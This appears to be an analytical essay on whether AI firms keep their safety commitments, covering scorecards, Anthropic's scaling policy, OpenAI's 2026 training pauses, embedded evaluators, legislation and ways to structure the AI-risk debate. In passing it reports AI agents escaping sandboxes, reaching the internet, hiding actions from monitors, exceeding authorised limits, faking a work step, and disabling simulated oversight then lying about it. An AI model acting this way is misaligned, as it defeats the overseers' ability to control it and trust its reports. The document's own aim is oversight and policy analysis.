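In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to guard their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check compliance.

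In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 firms had met each indicator. They counted only what the firms themselves had published by the end of 2024.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The journal's summary gives the average as 52%. The paper also gives averages of 53.3% and 54%, but the 16 scores it lists average 52.5%.

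Firms scored lowest on securing their model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven firms scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. One passage gives the average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because even if the other five firms all scored two-thirds, the average would be only 21%.

A zero means that a firm had published no evidence of protecting its weights, not that it had left them unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything, and a firm may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Secrecy is harder to justify for rewards to people who report flaws, since nobody can claim a reward without knowing that it exists, but eight firms scored zero there too.

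High scores can mislead as well. Fourteen of the 16 firms got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the 16 made no models that produce either. OpenAI met all three indicators for red-teaming. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a whistleblower who told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so a firm could earn the same point for a rushed test as for a careful one.

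The scoring also involved a good deal of judgement. Two of the researchers rated every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 results. Firms met about half the indicators, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. A difference of a few points between two firms is therefore weak evidence that one did better than the other.

The study has no comparison group either. Every firm had published its models' capabilities, but firms would have done that without any promise to the White House, because it also advertises the models. As with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, a firm can look good on a list of practices even if its commitments didn't change what it did.

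### Later scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI firms promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Each firm was supposed to specify what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve safety frameworks that firms had published by late 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A firm that combined the best parts of all twelve could have scored about 50%. Almost no firm gave a numerical limit for acceptable risk or named a level of capability at which it would stop development.

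These scores measure the quality of a firm's promise, not whether the firm kept it, so a firm could fully follow a framework that scored 10%. But without the missing stopping points, nobody can tell whether a firm has broken the most important part of what it promised in Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades firms on their practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese firms got grades around D. No firm got more than a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it has an interest in low grades, although it doesn't award them itself. The panel judged firms by what it thought they should do, so a low grade isn't evidence that a firm broke a promise.

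### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Anthropic promised that if its models were about to outgrow its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It offered more disclosure instead, through published roadmaps for its safety work and regular risk reports on its models.

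Anthropic argued that a careful firm that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the firms with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace of AI development and the careful firm would lose its chance to study the most advanced models. The argument has the same structure as our two-firm example, in which a firm that pauses alone gets nothing.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic gave up the promise as that point approached. Anthropic cited competition from rivals, but it already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It could answer that it hoped then that other firms and governments would adopt similar rules, and that too few did. That would explain the change, but it would also mean that the original pledge depended on others adopting such rules, a condition most readers would not have noticed.

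The new wording also lets Anthropic decide for itself when it is released from its commitment. If its rivals adopted the same rule, a close race would release every firm. There is no agreed way to measure a firm's lead, and each firm keeps its best models secret for months.

Anthropic at least changed its policy openly, which is better than ignoring it quietly. But it could withdraw the pledge while risking only some bad publicity. Employees and customers who had chosen the company partly because of that pledge could not hold it to the old terms.

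OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By early 2026, both companies had policies that let them loosen their requirements in response to competitors.

### What stopped in 2026, and for how long?

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The attack on Hugging Face prompted these steps, which OpenAI's policies had not clearly required. The two-week pause covered the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

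OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped more of its work, including other training, tests and internal use of its most capable models with tools. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

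OpenAI spent part of those 11 days having teams of AI agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed, and said its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

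Outsiders can't fully confirm that the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside could object beforehand.

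At the end of September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Resuming training is a separate decision from releasing this model, and it is unclear whether OpenAI will ever release it.

Anthropic made smaller cuts. On 31 August it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A halt was sensible because its models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests. But stopping outside evaluations also reduces what outsiders learn, so that part doesn't seem purely a gain for safety.

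OpenAI lost 11 days of training during these pauses, while its rivals carried on. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. If OpenAI is moving equally fast, it lost the equivalent of about three weeks of progress at the old rate. OpenAI also gave up a release that it could have sold.

They are weaker evidence of concern for the public than that cost suggests. Even a firm that cared only about profit would have wanted to prevent a second attack after its agents had attacked another company, because another attack could bring lawsuits and stricter laws. An agent that ignores its limits is also a poor product. Chemical firms likewise reduced the accidents that hurt them without reducing the pollution that hurt others. A firm would show more concern for the public if it stopped because of a danger it had found privately and could have kept secret.

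### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September essay included one promise that Anthropic made without waiting for its rivals, which was to let in embedded evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Until recently, outside groups mostly tested finished models shortly before their release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Some of the danger also comes from a company's procedures, since its monitors may not cover every use of a model. Apollo would gain from a move to embedded evaluators because it wants to be one, but its point about timing is still correct.

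In September neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would give the BBC a start date, according to the Albanian news site Mesazhi. But Anthropic kept this part of its promise fairly quickly. On 15 October, about five weeks after the essay, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

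Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving the group more access and freedom afterwards.

OpenAI's progress is less clear. It has published principles for outside assessments, and METR and Redwood's pilot review shows that it let outsiders examine some internal systems before it made the pledge.

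#### Are the evaluators independent?

More than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the firms. Days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared their trade secrets would be exposed. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

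Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the people it examines, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

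The ties are a reason for caution, but they are hard to avoid in a small field. People who understand frontier models well have usually worked with the people who build them, and an auditor without friends in the industry might miss more. Money is less of a concern in this case. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the assessment it published in November, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

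The shortage of staff is easier to demonstrate. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people can't audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he prefers six to none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

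Gyges is also right about authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing its findings or by leaving, but it can't order the company to do anything. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors stationed inside banks, but those supervisors work for the state and a bank can't dismiss them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if they carry little weight in a firm's decisions.

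#### The first results

On 5 November, METR published two documents that came from an earlier agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes that agreement as separate from the September promise, but the documents still show what deep access can produce.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research substantially, but less than twofold. METR could also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

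The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have led most readers to think the figure was well below 2. No outsider could have discovered this without seeing both versions.

The difference matters because the scaling policy contains thresholds for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seems to have been crossed already.

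To its credit, Anthropic didn't block the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But the report discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish concedes that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promises a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

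His argument is reasonable, but safety and commercial interests would both justify the same cuts, so readers can't tell from the redactions which mattered more. The headline finding is also ambiguous evidence of candour, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and investors may be pleased to learn that its models are improving twice as fast. The finding about the threshold is better evidence that METR was free to publish bad news, because it has no obvious appeal to investors.

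In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. He committed the company to admitting evaluators and left the slowdown to later coordination with other firms, so Anthropic did not break a promise by speeding up. But people who heard only the essay's title could easily have believed that he had promised more.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by a law firm, and the White House's later statement set out four layers:

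- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that reviews whether the company is complying

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because those did not provide for anyone to check compliance. All six signatories except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Of those five, Meta and Nvidia scored zero on disclosing how they protect their model weights.

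Under the accord, each firm hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's loophole "giant" and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so stricter rules about auditors would bring her business. Her question is still fair, because researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents when the chemical industry introduced compulsory outside certification.

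By early December the signatories had agreed on dates but had not yet shown results. After administration officials met with them on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By then they would also announce how they plan to keep models from entering other systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

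Three months from signing to hiring an auditor is not especially slow for a large company, but the auditors awkwardly arrive a month before the standards are due. In January it should be possible to tell whether those standards are specific enough for an auditor to find that a company has failed to meet them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

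### The five tests applied

The table applies the five tests from the previous section.

| Commitment | Specific? | Can outsiders check it? | Costly? | Who decides? | Does it hold under competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly vague | Only from what firms publish | Mostly not | The firms | Unclear, with no penalty for leaving |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | Fairly | Partly | Potentially very | Anthropic | No, Anthropic withdrew it |
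| Anthropic's scaling policy 3.0 | On reporting, yes; on stopping, less | Partly, through METR's reviews | Somewhat | Anthropic | The pause doesn't apply without a significant lead |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Yes | Not fully | Yes | OpenAI | Yes, for 11 days to two weeks |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, except for redactions | Somewhat | METR judges, Anthropic acts | Not tested yet |
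| White House accord, 2026 | Dates, but few standards so far | Through an auditor the firm hires | Little so far | A committee of the firm's board | Better placed, since six rivals signed |

OpenAI's pauses weren't standing promises, so they belong in the table only as evidence of how it behaves when safety requires sacrifices. That evidence counts in its favour. Anthropic's record is mixed. It abandoned the promise that could have required the biggest sacrifice, then gave outsiders more access than firms had usually allowed and let them publish a finding that it may have crossed its own warning line.

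OpenAI stopped training and shelved a product, which is evidence against the view that the commitments are all marketing. But the only clear promise to stop disappeared before it had forced anyone to stop, which is a reason to doubt that the firms can simply be trusted. A simple explanation is that the firms do take some dangers seriously but want to decide for themselves, case by case, how much to give up.

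### Which promises are now law?

Chris Painter of METR told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary tests would not be enough indefinitely and that the world would eventually need "external assessments with teeth". Some legislatures have since made parts of the voluntary commitments legally binding.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, the subject firms had disclosed least about in 2024. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic danger.

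The bill's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so small start-ups are exempt from them. This weakens the accusation that Anthropic, which supported the bill, wanted rules that hurt start-ups.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its published framework but allows the developer to rewrite it. A developer that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore still withdraw a pledge to pause, as it did in February.

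The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together taking in about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025, or $1 million every 17 minutes. A fine that small won't deter a firm from breaking a promise that has become expensive to keep, although a public finding by the state's attorney general might do the firm more damage.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million.

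The European Union has gone furthest in imposing legal duties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, and can require the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

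That power answers the objection that nobody outside the firm can act on an evaluator's findings, at least for models on sale in Europe. It is less useful before release. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, there was no new product to withdraw. California's law does cover that stage by requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send summaries to the state. But neither California nor New York requires a developer to host embedded evaluators or to pause when its safeguards fall behind, so whether those two promises are kept still depends mainly on the firms that make them.

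## What terms would make the debate fair and useful?

Clearer terms would have prevented several failures in the debates of 2023 and 2026. The Munk audience voted on a motion with no date, Steven Bartlett's guests gave sealed answers to different questions, and Pinker and Alexander had nobody to make them define "superintelligence". Psychologists and others who study disagreement have proposed remedies and tested some, though rarely in arguments about AI.

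### Agree on the question and the standard of proof

Debaters need a question that specifies an outcome, a date and an assumption about what governments will do. "Is AI an existential threat?" specifies none of these. A better question is "If governments pass no new AI laws, how likely is it that AI will kill more than half of humanity before 2050?"

The wording of a question can matter more than any argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the two sides' estimates were much closer when the question covered milder harms. A precise question can also leave out what someone fears most. A person who expects humans to survive under the control of machines would give a low estimate in response to the question above, so asking about that outcome separately is better than broadening one question to cover both.

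An equal burden of proof means that anyone who gives a probability, even zero, has to defend it. It also means judging warnings and reassurances by the same standard, which people find hard. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. People tend to find fault with the study that contradicts them, and asking them to be fair and unbiased did not help. It helped to ask them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its methods had produced the opposite result.

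A moderator could ask both sides how they would have responded if the attack on Hugging Face had not happened. A sceptic who blames the attack on a careless test could say whether they would have dismissed a reassuring result from an equally careless one. A concerned person could say whether they would have become less worried if the agents had stayed in their sandboxes.

Anyone who counts the attack as bad news has to answer yes to the second question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and that a serious incident in a given year is 90% likely if it is real and 60% likely if it isn't. An incident should raise their estimate to 27%, and a year without one should lower it to 6%. If they adjust only after incidents, their estimate can never fall.

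### Can each side state the other's case?

Bryan Caplan, the economist who made the doomsday bet with Yudkowsky, proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, in which a debater has to pass as a supporter of the other side. He named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, measured how well people could imitate their opponents' arguments. They recruited 600 people on opposite sides of disputes about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three arguments for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Opponents then rated how much they agreed with the imitations. An imitation passed if they agreed with it at least as much as with genuine arguments for their side.

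According to the summary in Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, 54 to 71% of the imitations passed. If the standard was the average genuine argument, this is a stronger result than it seems, because only about half of the genuine arguments would have met it. Brand and colleagues also found that people who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. American voters did well in a similar test described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, in which 746 readers earned a bonus for telling real statements from fakes.

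An older study found some exaggeration when people wrote statements for the opposing side. In *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test*, published on Bet On It, Caplan recounts that Robyn Dawes and colleagues had hawks and doves write statements for both sides in 1972. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 statements that doves had written for them, compared with 11 of the 40 by fellow hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 that hawks had written for them and 8 of the 40 by fellow doves.

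People therefore seem fairly good at stating an opponent's case on familiar subjects, but the results may not carry over to AI risk, which is less familiar. Most people in Field's survey were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and someone who doesn't know a central argument can't imitate a person who relies on it.

Passing the test also doesn't bring people much closer together. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 people argue for their own side or the opposite one, either in a debate or in writing. According to Product on Purpose, writing for the opposite side reduced hostility the most, by 0.45 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group into its friendliest third. The effect had faded some weeks later.

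Taking an opponent's perspective can make people less open to it. Rhia Catapano's research, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open to Their Beliefs*, found that people write good arguments for the other side but base them on that side's values, so they don't persuade themselves. They became more open when they imagined an opponent who shared their own values. A sceptic who cares most about personal liberty might therefore learn more from imagining a libertarian who fears AI than from imagining a typical safety researcher.

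The test is still useful as an entry requirement, because it shows before the debate whether the speakers know what they are arguing against. They should take it live, since a chatbot can now write a plausible imitation in seconds.

### Looking for the crux together

Double crux is a method for two people to find the source of their disagreement. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning, developed it. Each person lists the beliefs that, if false, would change their mind about the main question. If one person's list contains a belief and the other's contains its opposite, they investigate that belief first.

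For example, a concerned person might worry much less if they thought AI firms would notice dangerous behaviour before it did serious harm, and a sceptic might worry much more if they thought firms wouldn't. They could then check how often, in the next ten serious incidents, the firm's own monitoring raised the alarm within a day and staff acted on it. OpenAI's slow response before the attack on Hugging Face supports the concerned person's view. But a single case that made the news is a poor sample, and a fair count would include incidents that firms caught early and never announced.

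The best evidence on searching for cruxes in this field comes from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and it isn't very encouraging. Even the best crux would have narrowed the typical gap only slightly. This may be partly because people hold a view for several reasons, so losing one changes little.

Stated cruxes can also be too vague to use. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Stating this condition is helpful, but two people could look at the same product and disagree about whether it "works". They would need to name the tasks and the acceptable failure rate in advance.

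### Interests and the chair

Debaters can easily declare their interests, but this may achieve little. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that interest, they exaggerated more, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

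An audience therefore also needs information from someone without the same interest. In the AI debate, speakers on both sides have interests to declare, such as shares in a chip maker, a salary from an AI firm, grants from a foundation that funds work on AI risk, or income from a podcast or book that depends on a firm opinion.

A neutral chair can enforce the other conditions. The chair can stop a speaker who moves from whether the risk exists to what governments should do, and can ask anyone who says "soon" for a date. Both sides are more likely to accept the chair's authority if they choose the chair together.

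There is some evidence that good mediation helps. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments in which a language model drafted statements that groups divided over British public policy might accept. The British participants preferred the model's drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. In a debate about AI risk, however, a mediator built by an AI firm would hardly be neutral.

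### Outsiders argue from what firms publish

Good debate rules can't make up for missing evidence. AI firms know which data they used to train a model, what went wrong during development and how it performed in internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that firms keep much of this secret. Firms can have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping their models secure.

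Outsiders can't easily reproduce the work either. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. Leading firms also have internal systems more capable than those they have released.

This handicaps both sides. A sceptic who points to a chatbot's blunders may be describing a system that its maker has already replaced. A concerned person who relies on hints from insiders can't check them. Anyone at a leading firm can end an argument by saying outsiders would agree if they had seen what insiders have. A reasonable rule would be that speakers can rely only on evidence that their opponent, or somebody both sides trust, has inspected.

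Better protection for whistleblowers would bring out some of the missing evidence. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, a practice it then dropped. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI firms to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers of AI aren't yet illegal. California's SB 53 partly fills that gap by protecting employees who warn about catastrophic danger.

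But whistleblowers provide lopsided evidence. An employee may risk a career to reveal a danger, but hardly anyone leaks that a test went well. A leak also rarely shows how common a problem is. One employee could have revealed that an OpenAI agent had faked a step in its work, but investigators needed access to the transcripts to find out how often this happened.

Giving outsiders access can produce reassuring results as well as alarming ones. Embedding evaluators in AI firms is the most thorough form of access. A less demanding form is a safe harbour, in which firms promise not to sue or ban independent researchers who test their models in good faith. This would let more people check what released models do, but not how firms use unreleased ones.

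### How an international report records disagreement

The International AI Safety Report gives both sides a common summary of the published research. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts guided the second edition, published in February 2026. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Narayanan, and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the AI Impacts survey. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. Contributors don't have to agree with the whole report, because it doesn't claim to represent each person's views.

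Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. They trace the disagreement to questions about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them. They then set out the evidence on each question.

Bengio and colleagues report that agents still failed at longer tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, though both skills were improving. Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". Bengio and colleagues caution that such results come from laboratories and may not carry over to ordinary use. The danger also depends on where a system is used, because a customer-service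 chatbot has fewer opportunities to copy itself than an agent that can create new servers.

This is more useful than a single number, because readers can see which step a sceptic rejects. But "some experts" could mean 5% of them or half. Surveys give the proportions, though they have the problems with wording and response rates described earlier. The report also covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it leaves out the attack on Hugging Face.

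The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) required the first edition's writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The writers also had to be open about contributors' interests and make no policy recommendations. Members of the international advisory panel who still objected to a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

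The same rules gave the final decision on wording to the chair, Yoshua Bengio, who argued at the Munk Debate that AI poses an existential threat. A sceptic could reasonably object to that, although Bengio's choice of advisers suggests he tried to include critics. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes instead that a United Nations panel have an advisory council that could change the wording of a report by a two-thirds vote and publish notes of dissent. Voting limits any one person's power, but it also lets a political majority rewrite a scientific finding, so the notes of dissent would matter even more.

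### What citizens' assemblies have done

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen members of the public, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. In November 2023 the British group Connected by Data recruited 11 people for a People's Panel on AI, whose members followed events around the Bletchley summit. Its recommendations included a global body to govern AI. In early 2024 Belgium's government convened 60 people for three weekends to discuss the EU's approach to AI.

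Earlier juries in Manchester and Coventry considered the narrower question of whether they would accept a more accurate AI system that couldn't explain its decisions. Most of the 36 jurors preferred accuracy in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but wanted explanations more in areas such as recruitment and criminal justice.

The juries show that randomly selected citizens can weigh trade-offs, such as accuracy against explanation, or a delay in new medicines against a reduction in risk, though they can't tell us whether superintelligence is possible. These trade-offs are partly questions of values, on which AI researchers have no special authority. So far the assemblies have been small, and governments have been free to ignore them. Most have discussed fairness, trust and regulation more than extinction, so there is little evidence on how an assembly would handle a subject on which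 the experts it hears from disagree.

### Must the sides agree on the risk to agree on action?

People often support the same decision for different reasons. The law professor Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose supporters held incompatible philosophies and religions. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled hearing that they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

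Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021, suggesting such agreements where people have to act soon and are unlikely to settle the underlying dispute in time. They had in mind the divide between people who study present harms and those who study long-term dangers, but the same reasoning applies to concerned people and sceptics. For example, two people could vote for the same law limiting AI systems that manipulate citizens, one because the systems violate privacy now and the other because they fear a future government could use them to make its own values permanent.

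Stix and Maas also describe a precedent from the 1950s and 1960s, when a community of natural and social scientists opposed defences against ballistic missiles. The scientists agreed on concrete policy goals, built links with Soviet scientists and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

They warn that these agreements can break down as circumstances change, because nobody has worked out where the shared support ends. An agreement made too early can also cut short a conversation that would have produced a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "developers should act responsibly", without committing anyone to a specific test or deadline.

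*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the last danger. It proposes two conditions for benefiting from AI: humans should keep meaningful agency while living alongside it, and competing powers need enough stability among themselves to make this possible. Hardly anyone would object to either condition. Predd and colleagues want the debate to move on to concrete strategies, but people who accept both conditions are likely to disagree about those.

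### A joint essay by opponents

In 2025, the writers behind two opposing accounts of AI's future wrote down what they agreed on. Three of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had co-written *AI 2027*. These three expect AI progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research, and to transform the world within about a decade.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect large but gradual effects because they think the main limit is how fast people and institutions can adopt AI, not how capable it is. They also think an AI would have to learn from real-world use, which takes time, before it could match people at almost everything.

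Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views.

The first five are mostly forecasts. All the authors expected AI to be at least as important as the internet and to soon match experts on most existing tests. They also thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would no longer be normal.

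Neither side had to concede much to agree on that last point, because it describes what would follow from strong AGI, while the original dispute is largely about whether strong AGI is coming soon. But defining the term did clear up a confusion, because the authors found that people had meant different things by it.

The other six points are closer to policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
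- Current AI systems should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on their own.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors and researchers, and face stronger whistleblower protections.
- Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

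Several large questions stayed in dispute:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | *AI as Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | More likely than not within a decade | Not any time soon |
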